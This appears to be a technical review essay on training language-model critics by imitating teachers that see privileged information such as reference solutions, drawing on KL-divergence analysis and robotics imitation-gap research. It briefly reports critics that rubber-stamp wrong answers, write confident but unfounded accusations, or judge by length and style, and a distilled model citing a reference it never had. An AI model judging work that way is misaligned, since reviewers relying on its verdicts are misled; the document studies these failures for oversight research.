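# Critics trained to imitate teachers who knew more than they do

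## How a better-informed teacher trains a critic, and what the critic learns at best

A critic is a language model that reads a task and a candidate answer and writes a critique. The critique usually goes through the answer piece by piece and ends with a verdict on whether the answer is correct or how it compares with an alternative. The answer might be a solution to a mathematics problem, a program, a plan for an experiment or a reply in a conversation. A human reviewer can use the critique to find the line that needs attention, and the model that wrote the answer can use it to make a second attempt. Developers also use the verdict as a reward when they train that model further.

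Much of the demand for critics comes from the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers kept commenting at about the same rate as before, and most of the additional changes were approved without comment. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch and offers automated code review as part of the response.

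In other cases, the work is hard to judge. Finding out whether a proposed change improves a machine-learning system requires training and testing the changed system, which can take a lot of computing. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built a critic that predicts the result from a description of the change. Some work is also beyond the reviewer's skill. AI-safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following Bowman and colleagues (2022), defines this as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

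Language models do not make reliable critics without further training. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of research designs that differed by a single planted flaw and asked which was sounder. The models missed many flaws, and the order of the two designs affected their choices. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, often approved wrong solutions to mathematics problems step after step, which they call rubber-stamping.

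To fix this, Tang and colleagues put a correct solution to the same problem (a reference solution) into the prompt and had the model analyse it before critiquing the other solution. The critiques improved, and Tang and colleagues used them as training examples. They left the reference solution out of those examples because the finished critic has to work without one.

The teacher is the model or person that supplies the examples, and privileged information is whatever the teacher sees that the critic never will. It can be a reference solution or, as in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the result of running the code under review. In other projects it is the outcome of an experiment or a human annotator's reason for a preference. Such information is attractive because it is cheap. Many datasets already contain answers, and a model that has the answer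 can teach a copy of itself that does not, so nobody has to pay for a larger model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed." Tang and colleagues point out that there may be no alternative for the most capable models, since no stronger model exists to teach them.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) warns that a student can reproduce a target text only from information in its own input. If the teacher wrote "step 2 is wrong" because it had seen the correct answer, the critic, which hasn't seen it, has to arrive at those words some other way. It might learn to check step 2, or it might learn that critiques of similar solutions tend to make that kind of claim.

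### Three training methods

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and draws one. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher receives the task, the candidate answer and the privileged information, and writes a critique. The developer usually discards critiques that fail some test, such as whether the verdict matches a known label. The critic's prompt contains only the task and the candidate answer, and training raises the probability the critic gives to each token of the teacher's critique, given the tokens before it. The loss is the sum of $-\log q(c_t \mid x, c_{<t})$ over positions $t$, where $q$ is the critic's probability, $x$ is its prompt, $c_t$ is the teacher's token and $c_{<t}$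 is the part of the critique that precedes it. The critic writes nothing during this process. It learns to continue the teacher's partial critiques but must later continue its own, which can differ from any it saw in training.

Privileged self-distillation has the student write and the teacher grade. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced a widely used version for models that solve mathematics problems. One of their illustrations asks for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The student's prompt holds the problem and nothing else. The teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, which adds a worked solution ending in 14 and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. Training then runs as follows:

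1. The student writes an attempt from its short prompt.
2. The model runs again over that same attempt with the long prompt in front. It generates no new text in this role. At each position it only yields the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token.
3. The program measures, position by position, how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's, and averages the result.
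4. An update to the weights moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which stay fixed as the target.

The feedback is dense. Robert and Qader calculate that a 1,024-token attempt, with a vocabulary of about 150,000, yields two tables of roughly 150 million probabilities each. The same method can train a critic if the student writes a critique instead of a solution. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) uses a similar method to train a model that writes grading rubrics. The teacher sees the question and a reference answer, while the student sees only the question.

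Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward needs no teacher's text at all. The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and a program compares each verdict with the known truth. Bai and colleagues give +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then computes for each critique an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

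where $r_i$ is that critique's reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. It makes all the tokens of a critique more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token gets the same credit, whether it found the error or merely ended a sentence, and a group whose verdicts are all right or all wrong teaches nothing. The hidden truth still enters the training, but only as a mark at the end. No one shows the critic how an informed writer would have argued.

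Developers often combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues fine-tune first, and so does *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that fine-tuning alone did not produce thorough critiques, and that rewarding accurate judgements and useful corrections added depth. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) combines both signals in one formula: a reward for success minus a penalty for differing from the informed teacher.

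### What perfect imitation gives

Suppose the imitation goes as well as possible, with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function of its input. Let $x$ be what the critic sees, $z$ the privileged information that only the teacher sees, and $c$ the critique. The teacher writes critiques with probabilities $p(c \mid x,z)$, and the critic writes them with probabilities $q(c \mid x)$.

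The usual measure of distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

The KL divergence between the teacher's and critic's distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. The forward KL puts the teacher first and penalizes the critic for giving low probability to something the teacher would write. The reverse KL puts the critic first and penalizes it for writing something the teacher would not.

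Take the forward direction. For a given $x$ the hidden $z$ varies from case to case, so training minimises an average over $z$. Let $\bar p(c \mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\,p(c\mid x,z)$ be the teacher's average behaviour across the cases that share this $x$. Adding and subtracting $\log \bar p$ inside the divergence splits the loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)=I(C;Z\mid X=x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

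The critic appears only in the last term, which vanishes when $q=\bar p$, so the best imitator is the teacher's average. The other term is the mutual information between the critique and the hidden fact, which is the number of bits a reader who already has $x$ would learn about $z$ from the teacher's critique. Averaged over inputs, it is $I(C;Z\mid X)$, and training on these targets cannot remove it. Supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum because its loss differs from the forward KL only by a constant that depends on the teacher.

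Several papers have proved versions of this result. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) proved the averaging part for game-playing agents and named the resulting discrepancy between teacher and student the imitation gap. In one of its gridworlds, the teacher can see which end of a line the goal is at and the student can't, so the student learns to step left or right at random. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derived the average and the leftover mutual information for language models.

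Yang and colleagues observed this floor in practice when they tracked the divergence between teacher and student during training. When the teacher was a different model with the same input as the student, the divergence fell steadily. When the teacher was the same model with privileged information, it dropped for a few steps and then stayed near its starting value. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The trained model also began to refer to a document it did not have. Partway through a statistics question, it wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'" and reconsidered its calculation.

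In their explanation, the gradient averaged over all $z$ points towards $\bar p$, which is harmless, but each example pulls the student towards the words of a teacher with one particular $z$. These pulls do not shrink as the student approaches the average, so late in training they dominate, and the weights start to encode accidental associations between problems and their hidden solutions. This part of the account is less certain than the algebra, but it fits the curves.

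The size of the floor does not measure harm. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the hidden information affects only which of two equivalent phrasings the teacher picks. The mutual information is then positive, but nothing of value is lost. For a critic, the leftover loss matters to the extent that it concerns the verdict.

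The reverse KL averages differently. For a given $x$ the loss is

$$\sum_c q(c\mid x)\log q(c\mid x)-\sum_c q(c\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\log p(c\mid x,z),$$

and a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to one gives

$$q^*(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\log p(c\mid x,z)\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x}\log p(c'\mid x,z)\big)}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to sum to one. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains that an ordinary average is large wherever any one version of the teacher gives a high probability, while a geometric mean is large only where none of them gives a negligible one. *PAST* (2026) concludes that reverse KL suppresses whatever lacks consistent support across the hidden conditions. Zhao and colleagues got their best results with forward KL. Penaloza and colleagues use reverse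 KL, as do Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *DemoPSD*, who also blend the student's probabilities into the target.

### A worked example

Suppose a large set of solutions all look alike to the critic, and 70% of them are wrong. The teacher, which has the reference solution, writes "wrong" with probability 0.98 when a solution is wrong and 0.02 when it is right.

Under forward KL the critic learns to write "wrong" with probability

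$$0.7\times 0.98+0.3\times 0.02=0.692,$$

which is close to the true rate. The leftover loss is the entropy of the averaged verdict minus the teacher's own entropy, $0.891-0.141\approx 0.75$ bits. Full knowledge of which solutions are wrong would be worth 0.88 bits, so the critic is missing nearly everything the teacher's verdict conveys.

The reverse KL result is easiest to calculate using odds. The teacher's odds of "wrong" are 49 to 1 in one case and 1 to 49 in the other. Their weighted geometric mean is $49^{0.7}\times 49^{-0.3}=49^{0.4}\approx 4.74$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.826. The critic now calls these solutions wrong noticeably more often than they are. The error grows if the teacher is more confident. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 0.98 and 0.02, forward KL gives 0.70 and reverse KL gives 0.94.

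An outcome reward pushes the critic further. If a correct verdict earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, a critic that writes "wrong" with probability $q$ earns $0.4(2q-1)$ on average, which is highest when it always writes "wrong" ($q=1$).

| Training signal | Probability of "wrong" | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL or supervised fine-tuning | 0.692 | 57.7% |
| Reverse KL | 0.826 | 63.0% |
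| Outcome reward | 1 | 70.0% |
| The teacher itself, for comparison | 0.98 or 0.02 | 98.0% |

The accuracies in the right-hand column can mislead. Accuracy rises from 57.7% to 70% only because the critics predict the more common case more often. None of them can tell one solution in the set from another. A developer who saw accuracy rise after changing the loss function could easily mistake this for better judgement.

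A critic that almost never objects would also learn to object more slowly under reverse KL than under forward KL. Suppose it starts out writing "wrong" with probability 0.001. The forward-KL push on the score behind that word is the difference between the teacher's probability and the critic's, about 0.69. The reverse-KL push is multiplied by the critic's own probability and comes to about 0.008. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the general result that reverse KL barely moves a token the teacher prefers when the student gives it almost no probability.

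### One critique at a time

Across many critiques, the forward-KL critic is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It calls 69.2% of the solutions wrong, and 70% of them are. But a user who asks once gets only one critique, which need not mention the 69% figure.

Out of 1,000 solutions from the set, the critic condemns 692 and approves 308. Because it cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones, 70% of those it condemns are wrong and only 30% of those it approves are right. The teacher, writing the same words about the same solutions, would be right in 99% of its condemnations and 95% of its approvals. The critic learned its phrasing from a teacher that was almost never mistaken, so it too expresses no doubt.

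The critic also samples the error it names. If the mistakes in the wrong solutions are spread evenly over five steps and the critic has no idea which step is wrong, a critique such as "step 3 drops a minus sign" reads like a real discovery but names the right step in only about one condemnation out of seven ($0.7\times 0.2=0.14$).

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this situation with a toy problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices that omit what the expert was told. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, as the averaging result predicts. It then predicts the prize with certainty, though its pick may be wrong, because in the records the opened box always held the prize. They call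 this a self-delusion. They also show that drawing an action from the averaged distribution amounts to guessing the hidden fact and then doing what the expert would do if the guess were true.

A critic fine-tuned on an informed teacher's texts makes its guess in the opening words. Once it has written "the error is in step 3", the only continuations in its training data were written by someone who had seen that the error was in step 3. The rest of the critique supports the guess with whatever details such critiques contain.

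Privileged self-distillation should suffer less from this because the critic writes the opening itself, without seeing $z$. Its words therefore carry no information about $z$, and the target keeps its 70–30 weighting however long the critique gets. After a false accusation, 30% of the target comes from a teacher that can see the solution is right and may take the accusation back. This matches Ortega and colleagues' conclusion that the right kind of error signal can train a model not to treat its own actions as evidence. Experiments would have to show how often an informed language model retracts a confident accusation when it starts from one.

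The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* traces miscalibration to the same source, a demonstrator who may know more than the model that copies the demonstrations. This is compatible with the algebra, because the critic's probabilities can be calibrated even when its sentences are not. The probabilities can be estimated by drawing many critiques and counting the verdicts. Bai and colleagues draw 16 critiques per idea and select the idea with the most favourable votes. In the example above, about 11 of 16 critiques would say "wrong", and the 11 to 5 split would reflect the critic's uncertainty more accurately than any single critique.

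### Information the critic could work out for itself

Two solutions can look alike to the critic for different reasons, and what the critic can learn depends on the reason.

Sometimes the input does not contain the hidden fact. A description of a proposed experiment may contain evidence about the result, since some ideas are visibly bad, but part of the outcome depends on details and chance that no reader could reconstruct from the description. The same is true of an annotator's private reason for preferring one reply. No critic, however capable, can get below the floor $I(C;Z\mid X)$ that this missing information sets.

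In other cases the input $x$ determines the privileged information $z$, but working it out is hard. For example, the statement of a mathematics problem determines its answer. The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ is then zero, and so is the gap, because the mutual information can't exceed that entropy. Privileged information of this kind is recoverable, meaning that the critic could get it from its own inputs, tools and computing time. The result of running a program is recoverable for a critic that can run the program or trace it by hand. Any gap that remains in such cases is mostly in wording, because a problem with one answer can have many correct write-ups and the teacher's phrasing will echo the one it saw.

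Yang and colleagues argue instead that a student which can neither observe the reference nor derive it must treat it as uncertain, and conclude that the gap stays open whatever the student's capacity. The premise is fair for a given student at a given moment, but the conclusion goes too far where the reference contains only information the student could have computed. A student that becomes able to compute that information is no longer uncertain about it.

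Measurements by Hossain and colleagues support this reading. They cut off failed attempts at mathematics problems at various points and had the model continue, both with the reference solution in its prompt (the teacher) and without it (the student). With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 77% of the teacher's continuations reached the correct answer, against 37% of the student's. With a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, the gap narrowed from 40 points to 17, with the teacher at 67% and the student at 50%. The comparison is a little loose, because each model continued its own failures, the larger model's failures were probably on harder problems, and the models were solving problems, not critiquing solutions. Still, if the gap depended only on what was missing from the student's prompt, we would not expect it to shrink as the student got bigger.

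Imitating an informed teacher strongly rewards a critic for learning to examine the work, as long as there is something in the work to find. In the earlier example, where 70% of the solutions are wrong, suppose the critic learns to redo one calculation. Redoing it reveals 60 of the 70 wrong solutions in every hundred and never makes a right one look wrong. The critic can now match the teacher exactly on those 60. Of the other 40, 10 are wrong, and the averaged target is to write "wrong" with probability 0.26. The leftover loss drops from 0.75 bits to about 0.27, and the share of right verdicts rises from 58% to 84%.

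Training also rewards the critic for using anything else that predicts the hidden fact equally well. If solutions that are short or written in a certain weaker model's style are more often wrong in the training set, then attending to length or style also lowers the loss, and may be far easier to learn than the calculation.

Checking, then, means reaching a verdict through steps that would come out differently if the relevant part of the work were different. Suppose someone answers the derivative problem above by writing $f'(x)=3x+2$ and concluding $f'(2)=8$. A critic that differentiates $3x^2$, gets $6x$ and objects to the first line has checked it, and would drop the objection if the line had $6x$ instead. A critic that objects because the solution is short might write the same critique word for word, but it would also object to the corrected version.

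The teacher's text also matters here, because a teacher with the answer can skip the calculation. It can reject an answer of 8 just by writing that 8 is not 14. Tang and colleagues found critiques like this, which approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it did not match, and they built a filter to remove them. Comparing answers is a sound way for the teacher to judge, but a critic that copies it has to produce the 14 itself, and the example contains none of the steps for doing so.

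## Robots and game agents that imitate teachers with fuller views

Robotics researchers encountered teachers that skip steps well before anyone trained language models as critics. They often train robots in simulation, where the program stores the position of every object and the friction of the ground. A teacher that reads these values directly learns fast, and a student with only a camera or joint sensors then copies the teacher. Some students perform nearly as well as their teachers, and others do little better than chance.

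The "lighthouse" task of Weihs and colleagues is a simple case in which imitation fails. An agent starts in the middle of a line of positions numbered from $-N$ to $N$, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only $i$ steps in each direction, though it remembers everything it has seen and done. The student could search well by walking one way until the end comes into view and turning round if the goal isn't there. But the teacher never has to search, so it never demonstrates this. Until the student sees an end, the teacher's labels are equally likely to be "left" or "right", so the student learns to step each way with probability 1/2. It wanders until an end comes into view, then heads for the goal.

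The imitator's random walk takes $(N-i)^2$ steps on average to bring an end into view, while the search policy takes $N-i$. In both cases the goal is then $N$ steps away on average. With $N=20$ and $i=1$, the imitator needs an average of 381 steps, the search policy 39 and the teacher 20.

More training would not help, because the wanderer has a lower imitation loss than a student that always starts by going right. That student's loss would be infinite, since it would give zero probability to half of the teacher's actions. The wanderer plays the teacher's average action, as the averaging result of Weihs and colleagues predicts. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" when its student can learn only this average.

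In a two-dimensional version of the task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. But the teachers that saw furthest did not consistently produce the worst students.

### Students that recover what they need

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car this way and got a very different result. Their teacher drove from a bird's-eye map that marked lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The student had one forward-facing camera, its speed and a command such as "turn left". Learning to drive from images normally means learning to see and act at the same time. With the map, the teacher could learn mainly how to act, which left the student to learn mainly how to see. The student completed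 every route in an unfamiliar town on a standard driving benchmark.

The privileged teacher was useful largely because it could show the student what to do in any situation. On one set of routes, a student that copied the original autopilot succeeded 20% of the time, and a student that copied the map-reading teacher on the same recordings succeeded 16% of the time, so the teacher's extra information was not enough by itself. Success rose to 64% when the teacher also labelled situations that the student had driven into. It rose to 96% when the teacher instead showed what it would do under every possible command at each moment, and to 100% with both.

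In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using information that no single sensor reading reveals. One network compressed 17 values, including payload, motor strength and friction, into eight numbers, which the robot received as part of its input while learning to walk. A second network then learned to estimate those eight numbers from the robot's last half second of movements and commands. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on ice and on concrete.

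In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimated numbers and 76.2% with the true ones. A robot trained on the same range of conditions without identifying them succeeded in 62.4%. When the real robot began to slip on oily plastic, two of the estimated numbers changed, and the robot then recovered its gait.

What separates these successes from the lighthouse is whether the student's inputs determine the teacher's action. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for a zero gap: once we know the student's observation, the teacher's observation must carry no further information about what the teacher will do. For cases in between, *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) gives a ceiling. A student that sees $x$ can match the teacher's action $a^\star$ at a rate of at most

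$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_a P(a^\star=a\mid x)\Big],$$

whatever its architecture or training. In the middle of the lighthouse line this is 50%.

The condition concerns the teacher's action, so the student does not have to reconstruct everything the teacher saw, and trying to can make it perform worse. Chen and colleagues also built a driver that first predicted the whole map from the camera image and then acted on the prediction. In the unfamiliar town it completed between 30% and 65% of routes, while the student that learned the actions directly completed 100%. The map-predicting driver failed because it predicted wrong maps from images only slightly unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that a robot that estimated the 17 physical values themselves succeeded only 56.5% of the time.

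A student also doesn't always recover what its inputs contain. On a newer version of the simulator, in regular traffic, the camera-only driver succeeded on 94% of routes in the kinds of weather it had trained in, about the same as its teacher. In new weather its success rate fell to 62%, while the teacher, whose map looks the same in any weather, stayed at 93%. Most of the camera images in new weather probably still showed the road well enough to drive, but the student had not learned to use them.

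A longer history closes the gap when the student's ordinary behaviour produces evidence about the hidden fact. Walking, for example, produces evidence about friction, and *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024) describes a line of walking robots that infer the terrain from past measurements. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) lengthened the history to about two seconds for a two-legged robot. In the lighthouse, the student already remembers everything, but its past contains nothing about the goal until it reaches an end, so memory is of little use unless the student also goes to look. For a critic, the equivalent of a longer history would be more room to work through an answer before giving a verdict, which helps if the answer contains the evidence.

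### Why DAgger repairs drift but leaves the gap

Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains the student only on states that the teacher visited. After one small mistake, the student may reach a state it never saw in training, where it makes more mistakes and drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, the teacher labels each state the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken there, and the student retrains on all the labels collected so far. Repeating this gives the student examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and on-policy distillation does the same for a critic.

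DAgger comes with a performance guarantee, which Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, use to locate what it can't fix. Over a task of $T$ steps, the student's extra cost compared with the teacher is at most about $uT\epsilon$. Here $u$ limits how much one wrong action can cost, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest imitation loss that any available student could reach on the collected data. When the teacher has privileged information, this loss has two parts:

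$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\delta.$$

A larger network can reduce $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$. The other part, $\delta$, comes from states that look identical to the student, although the teacher takes different actions in them. Visiting those states more often only produces more contradictory labels.

DAgger can even make a student's behaviour worse, as in the lighthouse example. A student with memory might train only on recordings of the teacher's walks. In those recordings, a first step to the right is always followed by another, because the teacher goes right only when the goal is there. The student therefore picks a direction at random and keeps going. If it finds no goal at the end, it has no example to follow.

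DAgger supplies that example, because the teacher's label is now to turn back. But it also adds labels from the middle of the line, where the teacher's label is "left" half of the time even after the student has stepped right. These labels correct the student's mistake of treating its own first step as evidence about the goal. They also remove its tendency to keep going in the same direction, which happened to make its walk a decent search.

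Kim and colleagues saw a similar result when a robot had to find an object in one of three drawers and only the teacher knew which. Behaviour cloning picked a drawer and stuck with it, so it did about as well as a random guess. DAgger failed entirely. They argue that $\delta$ keeps rising with each round of DAgger, but this can't be right for a single state. Their formula adds roughly $1/t$ in round $t$, so the total grows without limit, whereas a student that spreads its probability evenly over the possible actions has a bounded loss. However, the share of the training data that comes from ambiguous states can grow.

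Mammadov and colleagues measured both effects in simulated tasks. In CollectHealth, a three-dimensional navigation task, DAgger raised the student's success rate from 28% to 84%, so drift was probably most of the problem there. In TunnelVision, the agent must cross a grid of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, but the student sees only the three in front of it and must turn to see the others. DAgger raised the student's success rate only from 12% to 15% in this task. When they repeated the tests with students that had the teacher's information, every method matched the teacher or came close, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

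### Imitating only where the teacher is predictable

The remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose is called ADVISOR (adaptive insubordination). It trains the student on a mixture of imitation and reward and sets the proportions separately in each state. An auxiliary output of the student's network learns by imitation alone and so estimates what a pure imitator would do. The weight on imitation in state $s$ is

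$$w(s)=\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{teach}}(s)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{aux}}(s))\big),$$

where $\pi^{\text{teach}}$ and $\pi^{\text{aux}}$ are the action probabilities of the teacher and the auxiliary output, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight falls. Reinforcement learning gets the remaining weight, $1-w(s)$. In the middle of the lighthouse line, the auxiliary output gives the teacher's action a probability of 1/2, so the weight is $2^{-\alpha}$, or 1/16 if $\alpha=4$. Once an end is in view, the auxiliary output matches the teacher and the weight is 1.

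ADVISOR was tested on a game with four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1 but needs a code of ten symbols. The other three hide one reward of 2 and two penalties of 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher goes straight to the reward of 2. An imitator opens one of those three doors at random, for an expected score of $-2/3$. The best imitation method averaged −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone got 0. Methods based on ADVISOR got 1, the most an agent without the teacher's knowledge can expect. Imitating first and switching to reinforcement learning later also did badly, at −0.17 or lower, because the student had to unlearn its choice of door and then find the code.

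The advantage was smaller in realistic simulated buildings. ADVISOR navigated to given coordinates successfully 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a named type of object, ADVISOR was well ahead after a tenth of the training, but reinforcement learning finished ahead, with 32% success to ADVISOR's 30%.

The weight can bias the student when the teacher's actions are only partly predictable. If the goal were on the right in 70% of episodes and $\alpha$ were 4, a "right" label would get a weight of $0.7^4\approx 0.24$ and a "left" label only $0.3^4\approx 0.008$. Since "right" labels would also be more common, the imitation part of the loss would train the student to go right about 99% of the time. Weihs and colleagues note that the weight can differ between states the student can't tell apart, and suggest averaging it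 over such states, which would remove this bias. A critic trained with ADVISOR would copy the informed teacher where a critic without the answer could predict the teacher's words, and elsewhere would learn from whether its own verdicts were correct.

### Changing the teacher, or when to ask it

Another option is to train a teacher that the student can copy. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train the two together and reduce the teacher's reward when its actions differ from those the student would take. This encourages the teacher to turn its head or take a route that makes sense from the student's viewpoint. But the penalty competes with the task, and in tests by Mammadov and colleagues it lowered the teacher's success rate from 100% to about 94%, while the students still fell short.

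Mammadov and colleagues' method, RAIL, restricts the teacher's input without changing the reward. One encoder processes the teacher's observation and another the student's. Training makes the two outputs similar when they come from the same moment and dissimilar otherwise. Facts that only the teacher can see don't help to match the pairs, so the shared representation tends to omit them. The teacher then learns the task from this representation by reinforcement learning, and the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

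Reward must not affect the encoders, because when Mammadov and colleagues allowed this, the teacher's encoder took in private information again and the students failed. The table gives the students' success rates. In the Corners task, the agent must reach a particular corner of a grid, and only the original teacher knows which one.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
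| Penalty on actions the student can't match | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| RAIL with reward also changing the encoders | 28% | 18% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

In Corners, a small network trained to predict the target corner from the teacher's representation was right 25.4% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, but it could predict the agent's own position perfectly. The teacher had effectively lost access to the target's location, so it had to learn to search, and the student could copy the search.

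In the two grid tasks, students trained by plain reinforcement learning, with no teacher, did just as well. RAIL was better in CollectHealth, where the student has to learn from images, so the teacher's remaining advantage may be mainly that its input is simpler. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, also without altering the reward. The equivalent for a critic would be a teacher that learns to write critiques using only the features of the answer that the critic can also extract.

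Kim and colleagues keep the fully informed teacher but change how the student uses it. Their first method, CritiQ, asks for a correction only when the student reaches a state unlike any the teacher has visited. In the drawer task, the teacher can then show the robot how to recover after opening an empty drawer, without adding contradictory labels about which drawer to try first. With CritiQ, the robot found the object in 78% of simulated trials and 66% of real ones. A critic trained this way would consult the informed teacher only when its draft critique does something the teacher's critiques never do, such as insisting on an error that isn't there.

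Their second method, ReTRy, uses the teacher only to choose where practice begins. The student learns by reinforcement learning, starting from states along the teacher's paths, including paths on which the teacher recovers from the student's mistakes. Starting close to success makes it much easier to find a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved the drawer task, while ReTRy succeeded in all 12 trials on the real robot. It took longer to train than CritiQ, however. A critic could similarly start from an informed teacher's half-finished critique and earn a reward for completing it with the right verdict.

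### Adding exploration that nobody demonstrated

Sometimes the student needs an action that the teacher never demonstrates. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of a classic puzzle with two doors. Opening the door with gold behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with a tiger behind it gives −100. The agent can listen for the tiger first, for a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. An agent that copies the expert opens a random door and averages about −45, while an agent that listens and hears correctly gets about 9. If the agent might mishear, it has to be more than about 91% sure that gold is behind a door before opening it has a positive expected reward, since $10b$ exceeds $100(1-b)$ only when the probability $b$ of gold is above $10/11$.

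Their method first infers which rewards would explain the expert's demonstrations, in this case that gold is good and tigers are bad, rather than copying the expert's actions directly. The demonstrations include no listening, so the method cannot infer the penalty for listening from them. The designer therefore supplies a prior, a probability distribution over that penalty. The method then computes the policy with the best expected return given the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, the agents explored when the expert had known more than they did and otherwise behaved like the expert.

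This method doesn't require observed rewards, but it does require a simulator and a sensible prior. The agent will guess if the designer sets the penalty for listening too high, and will listen more than it should if the penalty is too low. To apply this to a critic, a developer would add an option missing from the teacher's critiques, such as running a test or declining to give a verdict, and set a penalty for using it.

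### Privileged information for the value function only

In many reinforcement-learning systems, a second network called the value function predicts how much reward is still to come. Training credits an action with the difference between the actual return and this prediction. The robotics literature calls the value function the critic and the policy the actor. In an asymmetric actor-critic, only the value function receives the privileged information. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2025) describes one such navigation system. Its value function receives the exact locations of obstacles, while its policy uses sensor history and an imperfect map.

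Suppose a robot typically earns 100 points on dry ground and 20 on ice, the two are equally common, and careful foot placement adds 2 points on either. A value function that doesn't get the ground type as input predicts about 60. A careful step on ice then scores far below the prediction, while a careless one on dry ground scores far above it. If the value function does get the ground type, its predictions account for most of the difference between ice and dry ground, so the 2 points from careful placement are easier to detect.

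The value function uses the privileged information, but the policy never has to imitate it. As long as training uses complete returns, subtracting a prediction that doesn't depend on the chosen action makes the policy update less noisy without changing its expected value. But the value function doesn't provide demonstrations, so if the policy never tries the right search, training has no success to reinforce.

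Developers can therefore combine it with imitation. *GuideWalk* (2026) first trains a humanoid robot's policy with DAgger and uses the same practice runs to train the value function, so that reinforcement learning begins with reasonable predictions. For a critic, developers would give the reference solution only to the network that predicts whether the verdict will be right, and would not use it to write target text.

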